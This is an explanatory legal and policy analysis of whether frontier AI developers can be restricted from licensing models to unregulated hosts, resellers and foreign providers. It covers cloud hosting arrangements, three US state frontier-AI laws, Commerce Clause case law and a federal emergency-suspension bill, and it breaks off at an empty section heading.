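# Whether regulated AI developers can be barred from contracting with unregulated hosts, resellers and foreign providers

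## How frontier models reach users, and whom the rules cover

A partner restriction is a rule that limits whom a regulated company may deal with. Export control and bank supervision have used such rules for decades. They matter for artificial intelligence because most laws on the largest general-purpose models apply to the frontier developer, the company that trains the model, while other companies, some of them foreign, often run the model on their own servers or sell access to it. Where those companies have no legal duties of their own, a legislature can try to extend its law to them or restrict the developer's choice of partners. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and China have tried versions of both.

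A person or company is "covered" by a law that places duties on it, and "uncovered" otherwise. For frontier models, coverage usually depends on how much computing went into training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations, and a since-revoked US executive order required reports above 10^26. California (in SB 53) and New York combine computing power with revenue, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. A company that trains nothing never reaches a training threshold, however many people it serves, and none of the thresholds Ansari compares triggers a duty for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Other provisions may still cover a company that changes the model. Colorado's SB 205 counted as developers those who intentionally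 and substantially modify a system, but a company that runs an unmodified copy does not meet that definition.

### The routes from developer to user

What a law can achieve at each step depends on who controls four things: the model weights, the safeguards, the logs, and the ability to end a user's access. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it without the developer. The safeguards are the refusals trained into the model and the filters and account checks around it. A host is a company whose servers run a model for others. A reseller sells access to a model or cloud service that another company supplies. The table shows who usually controls each of the four, though individual contracts can change this.

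| Route | Weights | Safeguards | Logs | Power to cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud marketplace, developer operates | Developer, sometimes on the cloud company's machines | Developer | Developer; cloud company has billing and identity records | Developer; cloud company through the customer's account |
| Cloud marketplace, cloud company operates | Cloud company has a working copy | Developer trains the model; cloud company monitors use | Cloud company | Cloud company; developer only through its contract |
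| Reseller | Whoever runs the model | Mostly whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model; reseller has customer records | Reseller for its customers; operator for the reseller |
| Weights on a partner's servers | On the partner's hardware, sealed or unsealed | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Developer, if the machines must stay connected; otherwise partner |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Each host | Each host | Each host, for its own users only |

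A developer can quickly cut off all users of a model on its own service. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this after a US order of June 2026 required export licences for foreign users of two of its models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

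Cloud marketplaces are harder to classify because the same model on the same cloud can have two different operators. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude both ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs Claude Platform and processes what customers type, while AWS handles login and billing. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model and processes the data. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software into accounts owned by the Bedrock team, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. OpenAI tells its customers that AWS also controls the accounts for OpenAI's models on Bedrock and, under the default settings, does not share content with OpenAI.

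AWS is therefore largely responsible for policing misuse on Bedrock. In November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provided for AWS to keep all traffic for two recent Claude models for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some enterprise customers. AWS staff may review what the automatic filters flag, and AWS may suspend customers who break the terms, but it does not share the stored material with the developer. Five months earlier, AWS required customers to agree to the sharing of retained data with the developer before they could use certain models. A developer's ability to see how people use its model on someone else's servers thus depends on commercial terms, which the parties can change within months.

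The two roles are reversed for Claude on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic operates Claude there even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines, and material that Anthropic's safety systems flag goes to Anthropic for review, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. But Microsoft itself operates the OpenAI models on the same cloud, InfoQ (2026) reported. A statute that named only "cloud providers" would cover both companies that run a frontier model and companies that only bill customers for it.

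A reseller may sell access to a model without ever handling the model itself. Samsung SDS, a Korean IT company, signed an agreement with OpenAI in December 2025 to sell ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea and give customers technical support. Such a firm deals with the customers and so knows who is buying. Some developers exclude resellers. In May 2026 Microsoft offered Claude only to customers with billing accounts in countries where Anthropic sells, and excluded Cloud Solution Provider subscriptions, which Microsoft's resellers sell.

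A developer need not give up control of a model when it puts the weights on a partner's hardware. Google Cloud sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on customers' own premises, on hardware that Google certifies. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are sealed software environments whose integrity Google checks remotely. If the connection to Google fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the machines shut down until it returns. Google also sells an air-gapped version that customers host, control and manage themselves, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. That version needs no connection to Google's cloud, so a shutdown triggered by a lost connection cannot work there. Early adopters of Gemini on local hardware included the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and several Singaporean government bodies, according to SC Media's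 *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Cirrascale, an independent host, offers its clients both versions.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and each host decides on its own safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a case in which this helped the defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, was investigating an intrusion into its systems, and the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' code. It finished the analysis on its own servers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, so the evidence stayed in house. Attackers have the same freedom. Ansari finds that fine-tuning, which is further training by whoever holds the weights, removes the safeguards inside a model, though controls on a hosting platform can survive it.

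### One deal, three companies

Suppose a covered developer in the United States licenses its model to a host in another country. The host is uncovered because it trains no models and has no duties under the developer's home law. It keeps a copy of the weights on its own servers and sells access to a reseller, which sells accounts to local businesses. Three contracts link the developer to the final customer, but the developer is a party only to the one with the host.

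Real arrangements come close to this. OpenAI (2025) and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run through SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud, on Microsoft's technology. Nothing about such a chain is suspect, since customers often want a local company in charge of their data.

Suppose the host turns off a misuse filter to save money, and one of the reseller's customers uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The developer may have described the filter accurately in every document it filed, since the filter still works on the developer's own service. The host has the logs, and the reseller has the customer's name. The developer has neither, but it is the only one of the three that the regulator in its country clearly has authority over.

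Technical controls do not close this gap by themselves. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of models, and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. But those fifteen are ready only if the deployer cooperates, and Ansari's list of threats includes a deployer that lies about which model it runs. An older proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), would have cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI firms and regulators. It covers companies that rent out computing power and expressly excludes services that offer ready-made models, such as the host in this example.

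### Four ways to restrict the deal

The bluntest rule bars a covered developer from licensing its model to any uncovered host. A regulator can check compliance by reading the developer's contracts. But the ban treats careful and reckless hosts alike, and the reseller loses its supply even though no rule mentions it.

A conditional ban allows the deal if the host meets stated requirements, such as keeping the filter on, storing logs and identifying its customers. A reseller is harder to bind because the developer has no contract with it. The usual solution is a flow-down clause, in which the host promises the developer that it will put the same conditions into its contract with the reseller. Each further link weakens the arrangement, since only the host can sue the reseller for a breach unless the contract gives the developer rights of its own.

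A licensing rule requires the developer to get government permission before each transaction. Officials can then examine the particular host, and its resellers if they choose, without defining in advance what makes a partner acceptable. That flexibility creates delay and uncertainty for developers. Governments can also attach conditions to a licence. According to the National Law Review, a January 2026 US rule on advanced chips for China combined case-by-case review with nine certifications, including promises by cloud companies about model weights.

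The remaining option is to leave the contract unrestricted and hold the developer responsible for the result. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does this in part. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that signatories' duties continue to apply when they supply a model to another company under a contract. This gives a developer reason to impose its own restrictions on partners, and it probably knows them better than an official would. But holding it responsible is of limited use if it lacks information about what they do. If the host's contract resembles the November terms on Bedrock, the developer would answer for conduct it cannot see, and its only sensible responses would be to renegotiate access to the logs, buy insurance or withdraw from the deal.

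### Why the domestic party is easier to bind

Extraterritorial reach is the application of a country's or state's law to conduct or persons outside its borders. International law lets governments claim it on several grounds, and the running example involves all the main ones.

Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, so the host's own government can regulate the host's servers. A state may also regulate its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act, for example, American authorities can demand data from American providers even if the data are stored in another country. InfoQ notes that the act applies to Anthropic, as a US company, when European customers use Claude through Microsoft. Export law instead bases jurisdiction on the item supplied, so a controlled product stays under the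 supplier country's rules after it changes hands. One US regulation extends to weights trained anywhere in the world in facilities built around American AI chips, though the government has declined to enforce it since May 2025.

Domestic effects are the most contested ground for jurisdiction. In the Alcoa case of 1945, a US appeals court applied American antitrust law to agreements that foreign companies had made abroad, because the companies intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. If the hospital in the example is in Ohio, the same reasoning might support US jurisdiction over the foreign host. But an online service can affect people in nearly every country at once, and giving all those countries authority over one host invites conflict.

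A state can have a good claim to make a rule but lack the means to enforce it. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the Lotus case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. American officials cannot search a foreign host's offices, and foreign courts generally decline to collect another government's fines. Unless the host has assets or customers in the United States, or its own government helps, an American order may have little force. The developer is far less able to resist, because its managers, bank accounts and offices are within reach of the regulator, which can fine it or forbid the contract outright. The rule then affects the host commercially, because the host must sign the developer's terms to get the model.

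How well a developer can enforce its contract with a host depends on how the model is delivered. A developer that operates the service can stop serving a host that breaks its promises. If the weights are on machines that must stay connected to keep running, the developer can let those machines shut down. Once a working copy runs on the host's own unconnected servers, the developer can withhold updates and sue or go to arbitration, which may take years. A foreign host's home data-protection law may also forbid it to hand over its logs, and a contract with an American company does not override that law.

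### Hosts that need no contract

A ban on contracting cannot stop a host from downloading an open-weight model, because there is no contract to forbid. The developer does not choose the host and may never learn that it exists. Most releases come with a licence, but according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), use policies are often missing or not binding, and the licence frequently conflicts with the stated restrictions. Enforcement is difficult even where a prohibition is clear. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited, and concludes that legal terms give little practical security once the weights are public.

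This limits what a flat ban could do in the running example. If the foreign host were cut off from the American model, it could download GLM 5.2, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model with almost no conditions. The reseller could keep its customers, though they would get a somewhat weaker product. The National Law Review reports that US government evaluators judged GLM 5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older. The ban would delay the host's access to new capabilities but leave the host as unregulated as before.

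Open weights do not remove the need for hosts, however. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few users own machines that could run a model that size, so most will rent access. A government can regulate the host directly if the servers are on its territory. If they are abroad, it has to find something the host still needs to buy from a company the government can regulate, such as chips or computing time.

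## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and all three place nearly all duties on the company that trained the model. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The laws share much of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard because developers will operate their most advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

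### Who has duties

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Illinois and New York use the same figures. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment added the revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

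Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write and follow a safety framework, and the main fines apply only to them.

Light fine-tuning would not normally turn the foreign host in the running example into a frontier developer, because the California and New York tests depend on how much computing power the host itself has used. Illinois defines the term a little more loosely, which gives a regulator some room to argue that a host becomes a developer by further training a model already past the computing threshold. Common ownership does not make the host a developer either. An affiliate's revenue counts toward the $500 million revenue threshold, but the duties stay with the company that trained the model.

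| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Effective January 1, 2027 | Effective January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Access that is not "deployment" | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Same, plus research |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
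| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Limits on choice of partner | None | None | Auditors only |

### What "deploy" means when a host runs the model

All three laws define "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model so that the third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. A host is a third party, and its licence lets it use and copy the model. The developer in the example therefore deploys the model when it hands the weights to the host, before any customer has used it. The host also literally meets the definition when it makes the model available to others, but this has little effect because almost all the sections that impose duties apply to frontier developers.

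The developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. A developer that adds a host after release owes no new report, and it never has to name its hosts. A restriction that appears only in one host's contract is probably not "generally applicable", so the public may not learn of it.

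A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident pertaining to its models, including those running on other companies' servers. But the deadline in California runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and in New York and Illinois from the time it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred. The host has no duty to tell the developer anything, though it may report to the state as a member of the public.

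The developer would probably not have to report the hospital break-in. The laws limit "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a customer steers the model through the hospital's network step by step does not count, however much harm it causes. If the customer had let the model run unattended and more than 50 patients had been seriously hurt, the developer would have to report the incident once it found out.

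### Promises that depend on the host

A large developer's framework must describe how it handles ten topics, from risk thresholds to internal governance. Distribution through hosts and resellers is not on the list, but the text still supports a good argument that the framework must address it. The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models, which include those running on a host's servers. It must also explain how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, and licensing a model to a host is deployment. A framework that covered only the developer's own website would leave out part of that decision.

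The laws leave the amount of detail largely to the developer. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York, in the bill text published by the New York State Senate (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A short passage on how the developer chooses its partners might satisfy either version. The security topic is less clear because it covers "unreleased" model weights, a term that no state defines. Weights on a host's private servers are unreleased in that the public cannot download them, but a developer could argue that it released them when it delivered them to a customer.

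Suppose the framework promises a misuse filter on every copy of the model, and the host turns its filter off. The ban on false statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that checked the host's settings before publishing would probably be protected, at least until it learned of the change and repeated the promise. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so the developer has arguably broken its own framework without knowing it. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so ignorance might lower it.

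The developer's best defence would be that it promised only to require the filter, and that its contract did so. Whether that defence succeeds depends on how the developer worded the promise. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical incident. That argument helps in a dispute about who caused an injury, but it may not answer the charge that the developer failed to follow its own framework.

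A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the developer to promise filters only on services it operates itself. If an existing framework promises more, the developer can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer's legal risk grows with the breadth of its promises, and it takes on almost no risk if it says little about its hosts, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to reach hosts through developers. The false-statement rules still stop a developer from implying that its safeguards apply everywhere when it knows they do not.

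Illinois may give developers a stronger reason to monitor their hosts. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, but the act creates no right to inspect a host's records. If the framework covers hosted copies and the developer has no logs, the auditor can only report that it found no evidence either way. A developer that wants a clean report would have to negotiate for the logs in advance.

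Some of this will happen by contract. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* predicts that vendors will repeat SB 53 disclosures in their own documents and advises employers to ask vendors whether they comply. Such terms give customers information from the developer. But the developer needs information from the host to know whether a filter is on, and none of the three laws requires the host to provide it.

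State officials are willing to sue over safety claims. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A case based on a host's conduct, rather than the developer's own, would be harder to prove because the host would hold most of the evidence.

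### Penalties on "any person"

New York and Illinois each have one provision that might apply to a host directly. Both states forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing the developer's owners, addresses and contact persons. The penalty clause is broader, allowing a fine of $1,000 a day if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without the required disclosure. A host that serves New Yorkers from a data centre in Albany is a person operating a model in the state, but neither state defines "large frontier model".

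The narrow reading is more convincing. The clause refers to the disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The form collects information about the developer, and only developers share the cost of running the office. On this reading, "any person" is loose drafting. A middle reading is also possible, in which a host may be fined if the developer whose model it runs has not filed. Hosts would then have to check that their supplier was on the state's published list before selling access, which would be a mild partner restriction on the host.

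New York could settle the question by regulation. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that has rulemaking power, according to Pozza and colleagues, and may consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could perhaps ask large developers to list the companies that host their models. A rule on which hosts they may use would be harder to justify, since the statute mentions reporting and publication but not the approval of partners.

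The act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Because the test concerns the model, a developer that serves New Yorkers from its own website is still subject to the act when it licenses the same model to a foreign host.

The only express limit on a developer's choice of business partner is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. A cloud company that owned shares in a developer could still host the developer's models but could not audit it. The legislature restricted a developer's dealings where it saw a conflict of interest, but it did not restrict distribution.

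### What California's vetoed bill would have required

In 2024, California came closer to regulating the companies that AI developers do business with. The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have placed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster, as well as on developers. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the duties on cluster operators "know your customer" requirements, a term from banking.

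A cluster came under the bill if its machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, could train AI models and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed a cluster needs about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to do the following:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
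- assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model, and check again before each later use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses and times of access, and hold records of its compliance for seven years
- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models

Fines on operators started at no more than $50,000 and could total up to $10 million for related violations. Most of these duties concerned companies that supply computing power to a developer. Neither the host in the running example nor its reseller rents capacity for training, so neither would have triggered the customer checks.

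Other parts of the bill would have affected the host more. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a "derivative", so the developer's duties of care extended to the host's copy. The developer's safety protocol had to make compliance with it a condition of operating the model, possessing it or giving others access to it. This requirement came close to banning developers from dealing with hosts that refused the protocol. The bill also prohibited releasing a model for commercial use if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and giving the model to a host known to be careless might well have posed such a risk.

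SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to another company in return for access to the developer's products. A developer could have required a host to keep a filter on but could not have made the host pay the developer's fines, which would have given the developer more reason to choose hosts carefully. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, and the legislature then passed SB 53, which a later California State Assembly analysis (2025) described as much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 omits the cluster duties, the protocol condition and the rule on liability clauses.

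### Whether a state could ban the deal

A state law that barred large frontier developers from licensing models to any host without equivalent legal duties could be challenged under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and courts infer that states may not unduly interfere with such commerce even when Congress has not acted.

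A ban on out-of-state hosts would almost certainly fail. It would openly discriminate against out-of-state business, and courts uphold such a law only if the state can show that no neutral rule would protect its legitimate interest. The state would struggle to show this, because it could instead require filters and logs from every host that serves its residents. A ban on hosts that lack filters and logs, wherever they are located, avoids this objection.

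Extraterritoriality is a harder problem. In Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig (1935) the Supreme Court stopped New York from keeping out milk that dealers had bought in Vermont below New York's minimum price. In Healy v. Beer Institute (1989) it struck down a Connecticut law that tied beer prices in the state to prices in neighbouring states. In that opinion the Court broadly condemned state laws that control commerce wholly outside the state, and for decades companies cited it to challenge laws with large effects elsewhere.

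National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023) weakened that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The pork producers said the law in effect regulated farming across the country. The Court rejected any near-automatic rule against laws with such effects and read the older cases as aimed at protectionism. Under Ross, California has a strong case for setting conditions on AI services sold to Californians, even if a host in Texas or Singapore must change how it operates to comply. The host can decline to serve California, just as a farmer can sell pork elsewhere.

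That reasoning may not extend to the running example, in which the foreign host's customers are all in its own country. The Court in Ross distinguished Edgar v. MITE (1982), in which a plurality objected to an Illinois takeover law that directly regulated share sales between people with no connection to the state. A developer in San Francisco has an obvious connection to California. But in Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a seller's residence there did not let the state demand royalties on art sales made elsewhere. A developer would cite that decision against a ban that covered its foreign licences. California would answer that the developer makes its licensing decisions and may send the weights from within the state, so the transaction is not wholly foreign. Ross does not clearly resolve this, and a ban limited to hosts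 that serve Californians would be much safer.

Under Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), even a neutral law can fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. The justices in Ross disagreed about how to apply this test. Developers would argue that a host cannot run one model under many sets of state conditions, but this argument is weaker while the leading state laws closely match. They could also question the local benefits, since a host that loses access to a Californian model can download an open-weight one. The state would reply that even delaying access to the strongest models protects its residents.

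### Foreign hosts and foreign policy

A state ban on foreign hosts raises a further problem because the federal government conducts foreign policy. In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the president discretion to tighten or lift them. By penalizing companies for dealings that federal law allowed, the state law weakened the president's bargaining position. The Court went further in American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), which concerned a California law requiring insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors with claims. The Court held, five to four, that it interfered with the president's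 agreements with European governments, even though those agreements did not expressly override state law.

Developers would argue from Crosby that Congress has already given the executive branch control over exports of sensitive technology. If federal officials license a sale to a host in the Gulf and California forbids it, the state has replaced a federal judgment about a foreign country with its own. That objection would probably defeat a law that named countries or applied only to foreign companies. A rule requiring every host to keep logs is easier to defend, because it applies equally to a foreign host and one in Nevada and doesn't depend on a judgment about the host's government. The state could also cite Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board (1994), in which the Court refused to strike down a California tax on multinational companies merely because the executive branch had opposed it,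 so White House objections carry much less weight than a statute or an international agreement.

States have more freedom when they spend their own money. In White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers (1983), the Court let Boston require that residents fill at least half the jobs on projects the city paid for. A state could likewise buy AI services only from hosts that keep filters on and share logs with the developer. Its legal position would be weaker if it refused to buy from any developer that had unregulated partners anywhere in the world. In Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986), the Court treated a state's refusal to buy from repeat violators of federal labour law as regulation, because the aim was to punish conduct unrelated to the state's purchases. The Court also struck down the Massachusetts law on Burma, even though it was a purchasing rule.

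### The federal challenge to state AI laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also called for a legislative proposal to override state AI laws, but excluded laws on states' own procurement and use of AI from that proposal. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. A court has to find the law invalid, or Congress has to override it.

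Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on January 9, 2026. In October her successor, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body focuses on foreign and criminal misuse of AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its six functions. None expressly mentions suing states, but one is to continue the earlier task force's work and coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits over AI.

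The three frontier laws would be hard to challenge under Ross because they do not favour local companies and mostly require developers to publish information and follow their own plans. The Justice Department could much more easily challenge a state ban on contracts with foreign hosts. States have continued to legislate. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft would give developers federal duties and block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It is debatable whether that phrase would cover a state rule on hosting and resale.

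## The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders that also bind those who help the developer

A bill before Congress would let the federal government suspend a frontier model and fine anyone who knowingly helps the developer defy the suspension. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees. The penalty for helpers is the closest the bill comes to a partner restriction on hosts, and it applies only in an emergency. Outside an emergency, the bill regulates whom a developer may hire to check its safety work, but not who may host its models.

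### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as the state laws do, by the training threshold of 10^26 operations. The two higher tiers depend on the developer's revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
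| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test covers companies that spend heavily before they have many customers. A developer with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in training costs would be "large" under the bill, though it falls below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws.

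"Deploy" has nearly the same meaning as in the state laws, so the developer in the running example deploys its model when it delivers the weights to the foreign host.

### Rules for auditors and verifiers, but not for hosts

As in Illinois, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its safety framework, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

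A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organization, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier must hold a licence from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The verifier reports to the government and the developer at least every six months.

The bill lets verifiers hire subcontractors. A subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the verifier and owes every duty that applies to the work it does, while the verifier stays responsible for the whole assessment. The bill imposes these duties directly, so they bind the subcontractor even if its contract has no flow-down clause.

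Congress could write a similar rule for hosts, requiring a company that runs a frontier model to take on the developer's duties for the copy it runs. The bill contains no such rule, does not mention cloud companies or resellers, and sets no conditions on licensing a model to them.

Some of its general provisions would still affect hosting. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer secures "nonpublic" weights, which plainly include a copy on a host's private servers. A developer must also publish a new report when it significantly changes how it deploys a model, for example by releasing weights, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving the weights to an outside host for the first time might require a new report under this rule, but it does not under the state laws. The yearly audit must cover the developer's controls over how its contractors,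 which include some hosts, carry out the framework.

The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could try to make developers describe the safeguards they demand of hosts. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking power narrow, and a rule listing acceptable hosts would probably exceed it.

### How an emergency order works

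Section 8 lets the secretary of commerce halt or limit what a frontier developer does with a model, including its internal use, if that activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same scale of harm as the state laws. It counts help with "cyber weapons" as a catastrophic risk if that help is not publicly available, so an attack that a person steers could count if it did enough harm.

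The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than its ordinary meaning would, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A foreseeable risk can be present long before any harm is near, so the secretary could rely on that definition to act early. Developers would answer that it makes "imminent" meaningless.

An order can be limited to particular persons or categories of persons, uses, or channels of access, and it can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, the secretary could suspend deployment through any host that runs the model without a misuse filter but leave the developer's own website alone. That would be a conditional ban on supplying such hosts for as long as the order lasted.

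The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order on the developer. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary finds that there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
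3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding and lasts up to 90 days.

If the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the decision may come as late as day 40, which leaves the secretary five days to issue a final order. If the provisional order lapses before the final order is issued, the secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

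No court may review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington may set aside the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

A host has fewer protections than the developer. Only the developer can request the administrative hearing, and a company that the government sues for breaking a final order cannot defend itself by arguing that the order is invalid. The Supreme Court accepted a similar bar for wartime price controls in Yakus v. United States (1944), where Congress had provided a separate way to challenge the controls. A host would argue that it had no comparable way to challenge the order, although nothing in the bill expressly stops it from challenging a final order itself.

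### Whom the order binds, and what defiance costs

The order binds the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of both. It also binds any other person who has actual notice of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with any of them in the suspended activity.

Unless the secretary provides otherwise, the order extends to every model that anyone makes by changing the suspended model's weights, such as by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, or quantizing it (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). A developer therefore could not evade the order by releasing a slightly retrained copy under a new name. The order also extends to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. These clauses increase the range of models covered but do not add to the list of persons the order binds.

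Suppose the secretary suspends all deployment of a model and serves the order on its developer on a Monday. The developer ignores the order and keeps sending updates to an American host and collecting fees. The host reads the order early on Tuesday but keeps serving customers through Saturday. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so the developer could owe up to $60 million for six days. The host could owe up to $50 million for five days, because it had no actual notice on Monday. A reseller that knew of the order and kept selling accounts from Tuesday through Saturday could face its own penalty of up to $50 million.

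Wilful violators also risk a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison. Only the civil penalty clause counts each day as a separate violation, so a court might treat the five days as a single crime.

### When a host acts "in concert"

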